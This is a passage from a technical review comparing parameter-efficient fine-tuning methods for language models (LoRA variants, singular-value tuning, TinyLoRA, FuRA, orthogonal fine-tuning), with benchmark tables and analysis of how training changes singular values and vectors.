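In image classification with CLIP, LoRA did not match full fine-tuning even at higher ranks, but RandLoRA did with about as many parameters as rank-32 LoRA. VeRA and NoLA, which both make very small updates in random directions, did well with a few examples per class but fell behind as the training data grew. Such updates can therefore look good on small datasets, where researchers have often tested singular-value tuning.

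RandLoRA also works with reinforcement learning. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, RandLoRA scored 62.2 on MATH-500, compared with 61.5 for full fine-tuning. It also matched or beat full fine-tuning on three small competition sets, scoring 55.0 on AMC 2023, 13.8 on AIME 2024 and 18.3 on AIME 2025. A model can evidently learn from rewards as well through fixed random directions as through full fine-tuning, at least over the 50 steps tested.

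The adapters that started from pretrained singular directions did worse. PiSSA, which starts from the directions with the largest singular values, scored 49.1 on MATH-500, below the untrained model. MiLoRA, which starts from those with the smallest, scored 58.5. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low scores to using a narrow band of directions. A simpler explanation for PiSSA is a poor learning rate. Zhao and colleagues took each baseline's settings from its original paper, and PiSSA's were chosen for supervised training. Both methods also update their directions during training, so these results do not test frozen singular vectors.

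Under supervised training the order reversed. On the commonsense suite with Llama-3-8B, PiSSA scored 85.90, MiLoRA 84.96 and RandLoRA 83.28, but RandLoRA trained less than a quarter as many parameters as the other two. (Another table in the same paper gives RandLoRA's average as 54.96. The eight task scores average 83.28, so 54.96 is probably a mistake.)

### Rescaling activations instead of singular directions

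IA3 provides a different comparison because its multipliers rescale individual coordinates of a layer's activations, which amounts to rescaling single rows or columns of a weight matrix. In the 2 × 2 example, the output directions were the coordinate axes, so rescaling the rows would have been the same as changing the singular values. In a real model, each singular vector mixes thousands of coordinates, so the two kinds of rescaling generally change the matrix in different ways.

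Sun and colleagues compared IA3 with SVF on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The two methods train similar numbers of parameters, about 500,000 for IA3 and 580,000 for SVF.

| Test | Before training | IA3 | SVF |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.89 | 78.01 | 79.15 |
| MBPP-Pro | 64.65 | 67.68 | 66.67 |
| ARC-Easy | 88.59 | 89.10 | 89.56 |

On GSM8K, IA3 achieves about two thirds of SVF's gain. The gap is 15 problems, which could easily be sampling error. IA3 leads on the coding test, probably by a single problem. Sun and colleagues do not state whether they trained IA3 with rewards, as they did SVF, or on worked solutions, as they did LoRA. If they used worked solutions, the difference in objective could explain SVF's small lead on GSM8K. The table provides little evidence that rescaling singular directions works better than rescaling ordinary coordinates.

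IA3's scores fell further behind on tasks it had not been trained on. On MATH, for example, it scored 23.64, down from 24.54 before fine-tuning, while Transformer²'s versions scored between 25.18 and 25.47. But Transformer² could choose among several sets of multipliers, so this comparison tests more than the effect of the directions.

### Equal-sized updates in pretrained, random and task-derived directions

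The best-controlled evidence comes from methods that train a small square block of coefficients between two frozen sets of directions. Bałazy, Banaei and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-XS*, took these directions from the largest singular components of each weight matrix:

W′ = W + UᵣΣᵣRVᵣᵀ

Here Uᵣ, Σᵣ and Vᵣ hold the r leading components, and R is a trained r × r matrix. At rank 16, only 16 of R's 256 entries lie on the diagonal. LoRA-XS therefore mostly trains new connections among the leading directions rather than rescaling them, and it leaves the rest of the matrix unchanged.

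Bałazy and colleagues give a theoretical reason for using the leading singular directions of the pretrained matrix W. If the average gradient of the new task were known, its leading singular directions would capture as much of it as possible for a given rank. They then assume that fine-tuning gradients resemble pretraining gradients, and that W is roughly proportional to the sum of the pretraining gradients. The leading directions of W should then be close to the best ones. The second assumption is doubtful, because average gradients shrink and change direction as training approaches a good solution. Zhao and colleagues also found that the gradients of Llama-3-8B aligned with the pretrained directions no better than chance when the model was trained on mathematics.

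On Gemma-7B, LoRA-XS came close to LoRA's accuracy on GSM8K with far fewer trainable parameters. It scored 71.72 with 0.20 million parameters and 74.22 with 0.80 million, while LoRA scored 74.90 with 200 million. Plain SVFT scored 73.50 with 0.43 million. The comparison between LoRA-XS and SVFT is rough because LoRA-XS was trained on 100,000 examples and SVFT on 40,000, but recombining a few strong directions and rescaling all of them gave similar accuracy for a similar number of parameters.

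To test whether the choice of directions matters, Bałazy and colleagues trained three rank-4 versions on four GLUE tasks. The first used the singular vectors of the pretrained matrix, the second used random matrices, and the third used the singular vectors of random matrices. They tuned the learning rate for each version and averaged the results over five seeds.

| Frozen directions | SST-2 | CoLA | MRPC | QNLI |
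|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular vectors of the pretrained matrix | 94.72 | 60.11 | 87.50 | 90.94 |
| Random matrices | 94.72 | 58.53 | 85.78 | 88.80 |
| Singular vectors of random matrices | 94.84 | 55.27 | 84.31 | 88.34 |

In this comparison, the pretrained directions seem to help slightly. Scores are about two points higher with them on three tasks and no different on SST-2, which involves judging whether a film review is positive. Bałazy and colleagues suggest that judging sentiment is less like language modelling than the other tasks are, but SST-2 scores are also near 95%, which leaves little room for any method to do much better.

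Ye, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen Cores Need Task Signal*, ran a larger version of this test. They trained a 16 × 16 block in each of the four attention matrices of every layer and compared eight ways of choosing the frozen directions. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, every choice left 36,864 parameters to train. They used eleven supervised tasks covering arithmetic, language understanding and commonsense questions, with at most 2,000 training examples per task and three seeds.

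Their own method takes the directions from the new task. It runs 128 or 256 training examples through the model and records the input x to each matrix and the error δ that reaches the matrix's output. The average of δxᵀ is the task's gradient G. The method then divides each row and column of G by the typical size of the corresponding error or input, so that coordinates with large values do not dominate. It takes the 16 leading singular directions of the result, converts them back to the original coordinates and makes them orthonormal. These directions then stay fixed.

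The table gives the average score over the eleven tasks for six of the eight choices.

| Frozen directions | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, orthonormal | 73.8 | 79.7 | 82.9 | 63.1 |
| Random, as in VeRA | 74.8 | 80.3 | 85.7 | 66.4 |
| Smallest singular directions | 74.9 | 80.4 | 84.3 | 64.7 |
| Largest singular directions | 74.8 | 80.7 | 84.9 | 66.6 |
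| Task gradient, unscaled | 75.3 | 78.3 | 86.0 | 66.3 |
| Task gradient, scaled | 77.2 | 83.0 | 87.5 | 68.1 |

The largest singular directions beat orthonormal random ones on every model, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. But they barely differ from the random directions used in the VeRA version, which match them on the smallest Qwen model and beat them by 0.8 points on the largest. So two ways of drawing random directions differ by about as much as random and pretrained directions do. Details such as scale probably explain some of the difference, and the advantage of pretrained directions is too small to separate from the effects of such details.

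The pretrained directions help even less in mathematics. On Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuning along the largest singular directions scored 65.0 on GSM8K and 69.9 on SVAMP, a set of simpler word problems, while orthonormal random directions scored 67.0 and 71.2. With 300 test questions, a two-point difference could easily be due to chance, but the results give no sign that directions from pretraining are especially suited to learning arithmetic.

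Scaled task directions did better than the largest singular directions on all four models, by 1.5 to 2.6 points. On the 3B model, their average of 83.0 nearly matched LoRA's 83.3, although LoRA trained 200 times as many parameters. Ye and colleagues searched slightly unevenly, trying four configurations of their own method and two of each alternative, but the lead recurs across models. On SVAMP, choosing the directions from GSM8K examples lowered the score by only 1.7 points, compared with 5.1 for science examples and 7.1 for sentiment examples.

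Choosing directions using information about the task is not enough by itself to outperform random directions. The unscaled gradient directions capture the largest possible share of the initial gradient, which Ye and colleagues propose as a measure of how good a set of directions is. But on the 3B model, their average score was lower than that of random directions, and on WinoGrande they scored 54.0, compared with 68.3 for orthonormal random directions. The share of the initial gradient a method can follow is therefore a poor guide to its performance after training. The same caution applies to the 1/4,096 calculation above.

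Sun and colleagues object that methods like LoRA-XS lose information by keeping only the leading components, which make up a small part of a typical matrix. LoRA-XS does keep the whole pretrained matrix and restricts only the change to it. But their objection identifies a gap in these tests, because a 16 × 16 block uses a few directions and every pairing of them, whereas singular-value-only tuning uses every direction but only the original pairings. The results are evidence against the idea that the strongest pretrained directions are especially good places to train, but they don't show whether the original pairings are special.

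### Thirteen trained parameters

Reinforcement learning can succeed with so few parameters that the question of directions takes a different form. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, shrank LoRA-XS further with a method called TinyLoRA. It replaces the trained block R with a weighted sum of fixed random blocks:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V hold the leading singular components, the matrices P₁, P₂, … are random and frozen, and only the weights v₁, v₂, … are trained. The main experiments use the two leading components, so each P is a 2 × 2 block. With one weight per matrix, training only sets the distance moved along one random mixture of four terms. On average, half of that mixture's squared size is off the diagonal, so TinyLoRA is not a form of rescaling either.

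Several matrices can share a parameter. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 196 adapted matrices, so with 13 parameters, about 15 matrices share each one. The parameters take up 26 bytes at two bytes each.

Training this version's 13 parameters with GRPO on GSM8K raised the model's accuracy from 76% to 91%, and training 120 parameters raised it to 95%. Supervised training did much worse, reaching 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120.

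Morris and colleagues explain the gap by how much information the model must absorb under each objective. In supervised training, every token of the example answer counts toward the loss, including wording that has nothing to do with being correct, and a tiny update cannot store all of that. In reinforcement learning, the useful signal is the reward, which carries at most one bit per answer when answers are graded only as right or wrong. Four answers to each of 7,500 problems, over three passes through the data, provide at most 90,000 bits. Features that affect the reward keep pushing the weights in the same direction, while the effects of irrelevant features tend to cancel out over many samples.

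This is plausible, and it fits the poor result of supervised training in the SVF experiments. But the supervised data didn't come from the model itself, so the two runs differed in both the objective and the source of the answers. Supervised training on the model's own correct answers would separate the two effects. In the synthetic counting experiment described earlier, LoRA trained with GRPO beat that kind of supervised training, so the source of the answers is probably not the whole explanation.

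Morris and colleagues also trained on harder problems and tested the models on six mathematics benchmarks, from GSM8K to AIME 2024. The table gives the average scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Math.

| Trained parameters | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Math |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 13 | 50.1 | – |
| 196 | 53.2 | 43.7 |
| 392 | 54.4 | 52.8 |
| 100,352 | 54.6 | 55.0 |
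| All | 55.2 | 59.5 |

For the instruction-tuned model, 13 parameters recover 66% of the gain from full fine-tuning and 196 recover 87%. For the mathematics model, 196 parameters recover only 29%. A very small update therefore works best when the model is already close to the desired behaviour.

Some of what the model learns may be how to format its answers. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 76% in the GSM8K experiment but 88.2% on the same benchmark in the second set of experiments, where training 13 parameters raised it to 91.8%. A difference in prompts or in how the program extracts answers could explain most of that 12-point gap. If so, much of the 15-point gain in the first experiment comes from giving answers in the format it required. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already in the model and that training changed its style, for example by making answers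 longer.

Qwen may also have seen similar problems in pretraining. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same accuracy. With 100 parameters, a 3-billion-parameter Llama reached 60% on GSM8K while a Qwen model of similar size averaged 74%, and with fewer than five parameters Llama barely improved. Morris and colleagues cite earlier work on contamination of Qwen's training data as a possible reason, along with differences in architecture and pretraining. If a model has partly memorised a benchmark, a small change to its weights could raise its score without improving its reasoning much.

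TinyLoRA's success does not show that its singular directions are needed. Morris and colleagues varied the number of frozen components, the number of weights per matrix and the amount of sharing, but did not try replacing the singular vectors with random ones. Two frozen components worked slightly better than one, and more than two made results worse. They also compared LoRA-XS with ordinary LoRA at several model sizes. LoRA-XS was clearly better on the smallest model, but on larger ones accuracy depended mainly on the number of trained parameters.

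SVF trains 580,000 multipliers in Llama-3-8B, more than a thousand times the 500 or so parameters with which TinyLoRA brought a Llama model to 85% on GSM8K. With that many parameters, gains of a few points under reinforcement learning may not depend on using singular directions at all, so SVF's good scores are weaker evidence that rescaling those directions helps.

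## What changes when the directions are also allowed to move

The comparisons with random and task-derived directions all kept the chosen directions frozen. To measure how much freezing them hurts performance, we need methods that let some directions move. Some of these methods also train the singular values, while orthogonal fine-tuning leaves them unchanged and only rotates the directions.

The directions could matter a lot because they account for almost all of a weight matrix's adjustable numbers. A d × d matrix has d² of these. The singular values account for d, and the orientations of the input and output directions account for d(d − 1)/2 each. At a width of 4,096, that makes 4,096 numbers for the singular values and 16,773,120 for the directions.

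### Freezing only the output directions

In the FuRA paper, Zhao and colleagues ran an experiment that froze half of the directions. They wrote each matrix as W = UΣR, where R starts out as Vᵀ, then froze U and trained Σ and R. By the chain rule, with G again the gradient of the loss with respect to W, the gradient for R is ΣUᵀG. A step of plain gradient descent changes R by −ηΣUᵀG, and multiplying by UΣ gives the resulting change in W:

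ΔW = −ηUΣ²UᵀG

The coefficient on uᵢvⱼᵀ therefore changes by −ησᵢ²uᵢᵀGvⱼ, compared with −ηuᵢᵀGvⱼ in full fine-tuning. One factor of σᵢ comes from the gradient of R and the other from multiplying the change in R by Σ. Training SVF's multipliers gives the same σᵢ² factor but changes only the coefficients with i = j, whereas training R can connect any input direction to any output direction. Training Σ as well changes the i = j coefficients by a further −ηuᵢᵀGvᵢ.

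In the 2 × 2 example, the singular values are 10 and 5, so training R corrects an error in the first output four times as fast as an equal error in the second. With AdamW, the ratio would be about two.

If W is square and has no zero singular values, UΣR can equal any matrix P of the same size even with U frozen, because R can be Σ⁻¹UᵀP. Training does not keep the rows of R at right angles, so the columns of U need not remain singular vectors of the new matrix. In Llama-3-8B, freezing U limits the possible changes only in the two feed-forward matrices that have more rows than columns, whose outputs must stay in the space spanned by the columns of U. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes the same limit for methods that multiply W by a trained matrix on the input side.

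Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on Math-10K, a set of math problems, and plotted the results without listing the scores. The half-frozen version beat full fine-tuning on GSM8K. On commonsense questions, which the training did not cover, it scored higher than the pretrained model, while full fine-tuning scored lower. They attribute this to keeping updates in the pretrained column space. But that constraint does not restrict most of the matrices, so the different speeds along strong and weak output directions are a likelier cause.

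### FuRA's block version

The half-frozen version trains as many numbers as full fine-tuning and roughly doubles the computation needed to run each layer during training. FuRA, short for full-rank adaptation, reduces this computation by cutting each matrix into blocks of neighbouring columns. It decomposes each block separately, freezes the block's output directions, and trains its singular values and a small square matrix that starts as the block's input directions.

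A 4,096 × 4,096 attention matrix in Llama-3-8B becomes 32 blocks of 128 columns. Each block has 128 singular values and a 128 × 128 matrix to train, for a total of 528,384 trained numbers, or about 3% of the matrix's entry count. The freeze now restricts each block's output to the same 128-dimensional space as before training. The trained strengths belong to the individual blocks, so they are not the singular values of the whole matrix.

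Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama models on Commonsense-170K, a larger training set for the commonsense suite. The scores are averages over the suite's eight tasks.

| Method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 81.25 | 83.46 |
| DoRA | 81.80 | 85.04 |
| Full fine-tuning | 83.53 | 86.64 |
| FuRA | 84.41 | 88.01 |

FuRA trained 1.46% of Llama-3-8B's parameters, and its three runs differed by only about 0.2 points. Its lead over LoRA comes from a somewhat uneven comparison, since FuRA adapted seven types of matrix and LoRA five, although Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which LoRA did worse with all seven. LIFT, which trains about 6% of the individual weights and freezes no directions, scored 87.88, so a method can beat full fine-tuning on this suite without freezing singular vectors.

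In reinforcement learning on mathematics, FuRA had little or no advantage. With Qwen3-1.7B, it scored 62.5 on MATH-500, compared with 61.5 for full fine-tuning, a difference smaller than the variation between seeds. RandLoRA, which uses random directions, did about as well.

### Training the singular values separately

An ablation on Llama-3-8B varied what FuRA trains. The MATH-500 scores come from Qwen3-1.7B, trained with GRPO.

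| Output directions | Singular values | Input directions | Commonsense | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Trained separately | Trained | 87.91 | 63.6 |
| Frozen | Frozen | Trained | 87.12 | 61.4 |
| Frozen | Merged into the trained factor | Trained | 84.09 | 62.8 |
| Trained | Trained separately | Frozen | 86.79 | 61.2 |

Merging the singular values into the trained factor lowered the score on the commonsense suite by 3.8 points. This drop does not establish that rescaling is important, because the three versions with frozen output directions can all reach the same matrices, provided no singular value is zero. In each version, a block equals its frozen output directions times an arbitrary square matrix. The versions differ only in how training changes that block. Merging removes the factor σᵢ², so strong and weak output directions learn at the same speed, and a learning rate that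 suits one version may not suit another. More than two fifths of the drop comes from PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, where the score fell from 89.9 to 76.6. On MATH-500, the drop was only 0.8 points.

The version with frozen singular values, which keeps the factor σᵢ², scored 87.12. Training those values as well therefore added 0.8 points, far less than the gap merging produced.

None of these versions trains the singular values alone, so the ablation does not show how well rescaling would work without the trained input factor. The closest run used blocks one column wide, though column lengths are not singular values. Each block then has one fixed direction, and training can change only the column's length or flip its sign. After one pass through the data, this run averaged 33.18, about the score from guessing. That more likely reflects a failed run than the limits of rescaling,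 since plain SVFT averaged 80.85 on the same suite with Gemma-7B.

### A basis shared by all layers

Wan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *FRoD*, combined trained strengths with new connections between frozen directions. They built one set of input directions V for the whole model and gave each matrix its own output directions Uᵢ and strengths Σᵢ. Training changes

Wᵢ′ = Uᵢ(Σᵢ + Sᵢ)Vᵀ

where Σᵢ is diagonal and Sᵢ is a sparse matrix with trained entries at random off-diagonal positions. This closely resembles SVFT's random pattern, except that the layers share V, which saves memory. Wan and colleagues call the off-diagonal part a rotation, but adding such entries generally changes the singular values too. Their construction also does not make the columns of V orthonormal, so the entries of Σᵢ are not singular values in the usual sense.

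On six commonsense tasks with Llama-2-7B, FRoD averaged 83.53, compared with 84.58 for full fine-tuning, 76.88 for RandLoRA and 66.70 for VeRA. LoRA's average of 77.61 comes from another paper, and its scores on individual tasks suggest a different set-up. With 2% of the off-diagonal positions trained, a matrix 4,096 wide has about 82 off-diagonal coefficients for every diagonal one, but the main comparisons include no version that trains the diagonal alone. In image classification, FRoD matched full fine-tuning's average of 82.25 with 1% of the off-diagonal positions trained, and training 2% raised FRoD's average only to 82.80.

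### Keeping the singular values and rotating the directions

Orthogonal fine-tuning (OFT) reverses the restriction of singular-value-only tuning. It multiplies the pretrained matrix by a trained orthogonal matrix R, one that satisfies RᵀR = I and therefore preserves lengths and angles:

W′ = RW = (RU)ΣVᵀ

The output directions rotate together, keeping the angles between them fixed, while the singular values and input directions stay the same. Many versions use WR, which rotates the input directions instead.

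Ordinary gradient steps would not keep R orthogonal. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Orthogonal Finetuning Made Scalable*, describe the usual solution, the Cayley transform:

R = (I + Q)(I − Q)⁻¹

Here Q is skew-symmetric (Qᵀ = −Q). Any such Q gives an orthogonal R, and starting with Q = 0 leaves the model unchanged at first. To save parameters, OFT splits R into blocks along its diagonal, each of which rotates a small group of coordinates. With blocks of 32, a matrix 4,096 wide needs 63,488 trained numbers, about 15 times as many as it has singular values.

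A small rotation R changes W almost entirely through off-diagonal coefficients. If R is close to I + S, with S small and skew-symmetric, the change SW has coefficients (UᵀSU)Σ in the original singular directions. UᵀSU is also skew-symmetric, so its diagonal is zero, and multiplying by the diagonal matrix Σ keeps it zero. Rescaling the singular values changes only the diagonal, so rotation and rescaling make separate kinds of change, at least for small updates.

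In the 2 × 2 example, the input (1, 1) should give (14, 3) instead of (14, 1). Rotating the output by 8 degrees gives about (13.7, 2.9), which removes 98% of the squared error. No rotation can reach (14, 3) exactly, because rotation preserves the output's length and (14, 3) is slightly longer than (14, 1). The rotation changes the matrix by 1.56, compared with 1.41 for unrestricted training and 10 for rescaling. Its coefficient on u₂v₁ᵀ is 1.39, almost the same as the 1.4 from unrestricted training, but it also adds an unneeded −0.70 on u₁v₂ᵀ.

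### BOFT and plain SVFT on the same tests

Lingam and colleagues compared plain SVFT with BOFT, a form of OFT. BOFT builds R as a product of several sparse rotations, which lets it mix more coordinates than a single set of blocks can. Each score cell shows the GSM8K score, then the MATH score.

| Model | BOFT, trained numbers | Plain SVFT, trained numbers | BOFT | Plain SVFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
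| Gemma-2B | 1.22 million | 0.19 million | 36.01 / 12.13 | 40.34 / 14.38 |
| Gemma-7B | 2.90 million | 0.43 million | 71.79 / 28.98 | 73.50 / 27.30 |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.35 million | 0.48 million | 67.09 / 21.64 | 69.22 / 20.44 |

Plain SVFT scored higher than BOFT on GSM8K with all three models, although BOFT trained six to nine times as many parameters. On MATH, BOFT scored higher with the two larger models. These are single runs and most of the gaps are small, but the results give no sign that rotation makes better use of a small number of trained parameters than rescaling does.

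BOFT may be a poor representative of rotation methods. *LoCO* (Nguyen, Choi and Tong, 2026) compared four orthogonal methods on the query and value matrices of Llama-2-7B, with nearly equal parameter counts and the same mathematics training set that Lingam and colleagues used. The untuned model scored 14.6 on GSM8K. BOFT raised this to 45.58, ordinary OFT to 49.35, and HRA, which uses a chain of reflections, to 50.04. The paper's own method, also called LoCO, builds its rotations from thin matrices and reached 50.19. If BOFT trails by a similar margin on other models, a better rotation method might have matched or beaten plain SVFT on GSM8K.

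### Stronger results for rotation

Recent versions of OFT compare much better with LoRA and full fine-tuning. OFTv2, by Qiu and colleagues, reduces OFT's computation by rotating the input vector instead of the whole weight matrix and replacing the matrix inverse with a short series. On GSM8K it roughly tied with LoRA while training less than half as many parameters, scoring 34.65 to LoRA's 33.81 with Llama-2-7B and 46.02 to 45.94 with Llama-2-13B.

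The gaps were much larger for Qwen2.5 models compressed to four bits per weight and trained on long reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the orthogonal method scored 52.5 on AMC 2023 and LoRA scored 30.0. But the model scored 50.0 before this training, so most of that gap is due to LoRA making the model worse. The orthogonal method's largest gain over the original model was on AQUA, a multiple-choice test, where accuracy rose from 16.5% to 70.9%. With five options per question, 16.5% is below the 20% expected from guessing, which suggests that the model mainly learned to give its answers in the expected form.

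OFTv2's series makes R only approximately orthogonal, so R can slightly change the singular values. In *Amortizing Exact Orthogonality*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this error in 5,184 trained blocks. The worst block could stretch an input by about 0.7%, and most were much closer to orthogonal.

Their own method, RTOFT, trains W(I + S) with a skew-symmetric S, which takes little compute but stretches some inputs. Whenever the size of S reaches 0.10, the method replaces I + S with the nearest orthogonal matrix, multiplies that into W, and starts again from S = 0. A final correction restores the pretrained singular values, apart from rounding error. On the commonsense suite with Qwen3.5-9B, averaged over five seeds, RTOFT scored 88.38, LoRA 87.24, full fine-tuning 87.01 and OFTv2 86.82. The scores span less than two points, so the test hardly separates the methods, but it does show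 that a model can match full fine-tuning there without changing its singular values.

Leaving out the corrections let the singular values change, but it lowered the average on six GLUE tasks from 89.45 to 87.77. This is weak evidence against training the singular values, because S stretches the matrix as a side effect of rotating it and cannot adjust each singular value separately.

The most useful comparison for reasoning comes from *PEFT-Arena*, a benchmark by Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026) that shares authors with OFT. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with supervised examples and, separately, with GRPO, and averaged the scores over MATH-500, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024.

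| Method | Trained numbers | Supervised | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.3 | 35.3 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 20.2 million | 42.5 | 46.9 |
| OFT, blocks of 32 | 17.6 million | 46.9 | 47.9 |
| Full fine-tuning | 7.6 billion | 50.6 | 47.6 |

Under supervised training, OFT achieved 76% of full fine-tuning's gain and LoRA 47%. Quadrupling OFT's parameters raised its share only to 81%. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which started at 27.8, reached 30.6 with OFT and 33.9 with full fine-tuning, but fell to 24.1 with LoRA. Under GRPO the three methods finished within about a point of each other on both models.

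Methods that let the directions move can still fail in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with more than a dozen methods at the same learning rate. The model's average score on six mathematics tests rose from 40.5 to 42.5 with LoRA, 44.9 with full fine-tuning and 46.6 with DoRA, the best method. It fell to 0.2 with PiSSA and 18.0 with MiLoRA, which both let the directions move. It also fell, to 22.3, with IA3, which only rescales activations. Yin and colleagues tested no orthogonal method.

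Huang and colleagues did not test singular-value-only tuning. The matrices that OFT adapted in Qwen2.5-7B have about 530,000 singular values, and OFT trained 33 times as many parameters. Part of its success may come from those extra parameters. But under GRPO, OFT equalled full fine-tuning while leaving the singular values almost unchanged, so the gains from that training do not depend on rescaling.

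## How ordinary post-training changes singular values and singular vectors

To study how ordinary post-training changes a weight matrix, researchers decompose the matrix before and after training and compare the singular values and vectors. This comparison is needed because the success of methods that freeze the singular values or the singular vectors does not show what training does when every weight can change. The comparison is easy to misread, because even a random change to a large matrix can rotate many singular vectors by large angles while barely changing the singular values.

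### How a small update moves values and vectors

Let ΔW be the change that training makes to a matrix W, and let mᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀΔWvⱼ be its coefficient on uᵢvⱼᵀ. If the change is small, each singular value moves by about its diagonal coefficient:

Δσᵢ ≈ mᵢᵢ = uᵢᵀΔWvᵢ

The off-diagonal coefficients turn the singular vectors. For every j ≠ i, vᵢ gains a multiple of vⱼ and uᵢ gains a multiple of uⱼ:

multiple of vⱼ ≈ (σᵢmᵢⱼ + σⱼmⱼᵢ) / (σᵢ² − σⱼ²)

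multiple of uⱼ ≈ (σⱼmᵢⱼ + σᵢmⱼᵢ) / (σᵢ² − σⱼ²)

In the 2 × 2 example with singular values 10 and 5, unrestricted training produced m₂₁ = 1.4 and m₂₂ = 0.2. The formulas give rotations of 5 × 1.4/75 = 0.093 radians (5.3 degrees) for v₁ and 10 × 1.4/75 = 0.187 radians (10.7 degrees) for u₁, close to the exact angles. They are less accurate for the singular values. The estimated increases are 0 and 0.2, but both values actually increase by about 0.13, because m₂₁ is large enough for its square to matter.

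The formulas become easier to read if s stands for the average of mᵢⱼ and mⱼᵢ, and a for half their difference:

multiple of vⱼ ≈ s/(σᵢ − σⱼ) + a/(σᵢ + σⱼ)

multiple of uⱼ ≈ s/(σᵢ − σⱼ) − a/(σᵢ + σⱼ)

The s term rotates the input and output singular vectors together, while the a term rotates them in opposite directions. If two singular values are nearly equal, the s term's denominator is tiny, so the s term dominates.

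How far a singular vector turns depends on how close the neighbouring singular values are, as well as on how much the matrix changes. For example, adding 0.1 to both off-diagonal entries of a diagonal matrix with entries 5.05 and 4.95 turns the left and right singular vectors by 32 degrees. But the singular values only move to 5.11 and 4.89, and the output for any input of length one moves by exactly 0.1, about 2% of the output's length. If the diagonal entries are 10 and 5, the same update also moves the output by 0.1 but turns the vectors by only 1.1 degrees.

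Angles between subspaces avoid much of this problem. In the example, the two turned vectors still span the same plane. For the k leading output directions, the principal angles between the old and new subspaces are the angles whose cosines are the singular values of UₖᵀUₖ′. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, use a theorem of Wedin to bound the largest of these angles, θ:

sin θ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ / (σₖ − σₖ₊₁)

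Here ‖ΔW‖ is the largest singular value of the update. The bound can need an extra factor of two when the gap is measured before the update. If the matrix above had a third singular value of 3, an update of the same strength could rotate the leading two-dimensional subspace by at most about 6 degrees.

Subspace angles can also mislead. If the kth and (k+1)th singular values are very close, the largest angle between the top-k subspaces can again be large. If the comparison includes all the singular vectors of a square matrix, every angle is zero because both sets span the whole space.

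### What a random update would look like

The coefficients mᵢⱼ have the same typical size as the entries of ΔW. Suppose a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has singular values spread evenly between 0 and 4, so they are about 0.001 apart. Adding a random number of typical size 0.001 to every entry changes the matrix by about 3% of its size.

Each singular value then typically moves by about 0.001. But the coefficients that link neighbouring directions are about as large as the gaps between their singular values, so most individual singular vectors mix with several neighbours and can rotate far from their original directions. The input and output vectors rotate together because σᵢ + σⱼ is usually thousands of times larger than the gap σᵢ − σⱼ.

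Any small update to a large matrix tends to leave the singular values nearly unchanged, rotate individual singular vectors a lot, and produce matching rotations in the left and right singular vectors. These patterns are therefore little evidence of what post-training favours unless they are stronger than a random update of the same size would produce.

A small change in the singular values could be nearly all of a tiny update or a negligible part of a larger one. A better measure divides the sum of the squared changes in the singular values by the squared size of ΔW. This ratio cannot exceed 1, by an inequality that Zhu and colleagues also use. For a small update, it is roughly the diagonal share, which averages 1/4,096 for a random change to a matrix of this width.

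### Changes in the singular values

*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) reports the smallest changes. OOD, or out-of-distribution, refers here to tests that differ from the training task. The researchers trained every weight of Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen2.5-7B, first with supervised examples and then with PPO, a common RL algorithm. The main task was a card game in which the model must combine four numbers to make 24.

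In the query, key and value matrices of one early layer of the Llama model, the singular values changed by at most about 0.005 in each stage. The changes looked like noise around zero and did not concentrate among the largest or smallest values. The supervised measurement runs from checkpoint 140 to checkpoint 1,100, so it leaves out the start of training. However, *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025) gives the same range for changes over each full stage of a very similar experiment.

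These changes are about what a random update would produce. The supervised stage used a learning rate of 0.000001 and 100,000 examples in batches of 64, so an optimiser such as AdamW could move each weight by at most about 0.0016 in one pass. Random changes of that typical size would shift most singular values by a similar amount and a few by three times as much. The near-constant singular values are therefore evidence that the update was small, but not that it favoured rescaling.

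Two studies of fully fine-tuned Llama-3-8B found less even changes across the singular values. *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* reports that training on Commonsense-170K consistently raised the top singular values and left the rest largely unchanged. Zhao and colleagues trained the same model on Math-10K and found that a few singular values changed substantially while most stayed close to their pretrained values.

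This selective growth is the most encouraging of these measurements for the rescaling hypothesis. It is also plausible, because a singular value can change quickly if the layer's inputs lie mostly along its input direction. But uniform scaling can look like selective growth of the largest singular values if a plot shows the values rather than their ratios to the original values. For example, multiplying a whole matrix by 1.01 adds 0.1 to a singular value of 10 but only 0.001 to one of 0.1.

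He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, divided each singular value of a post-trained model by the value at the same position in its base model, then averaged these ratios over the largest 90% of values in all layers. The instruction-tuned models came from the developers of the base models, and DeepSeek made the reasoning models by training the same base models on long worked solutions from its R1 model. The ranges below cover the different types of weight matrix.

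| Base model | Instruction-tuned, all matrices | Reasoning, all but attention output | Reasoning, attention output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.902–0.908 | 0.951–0.972 | 1.355 |
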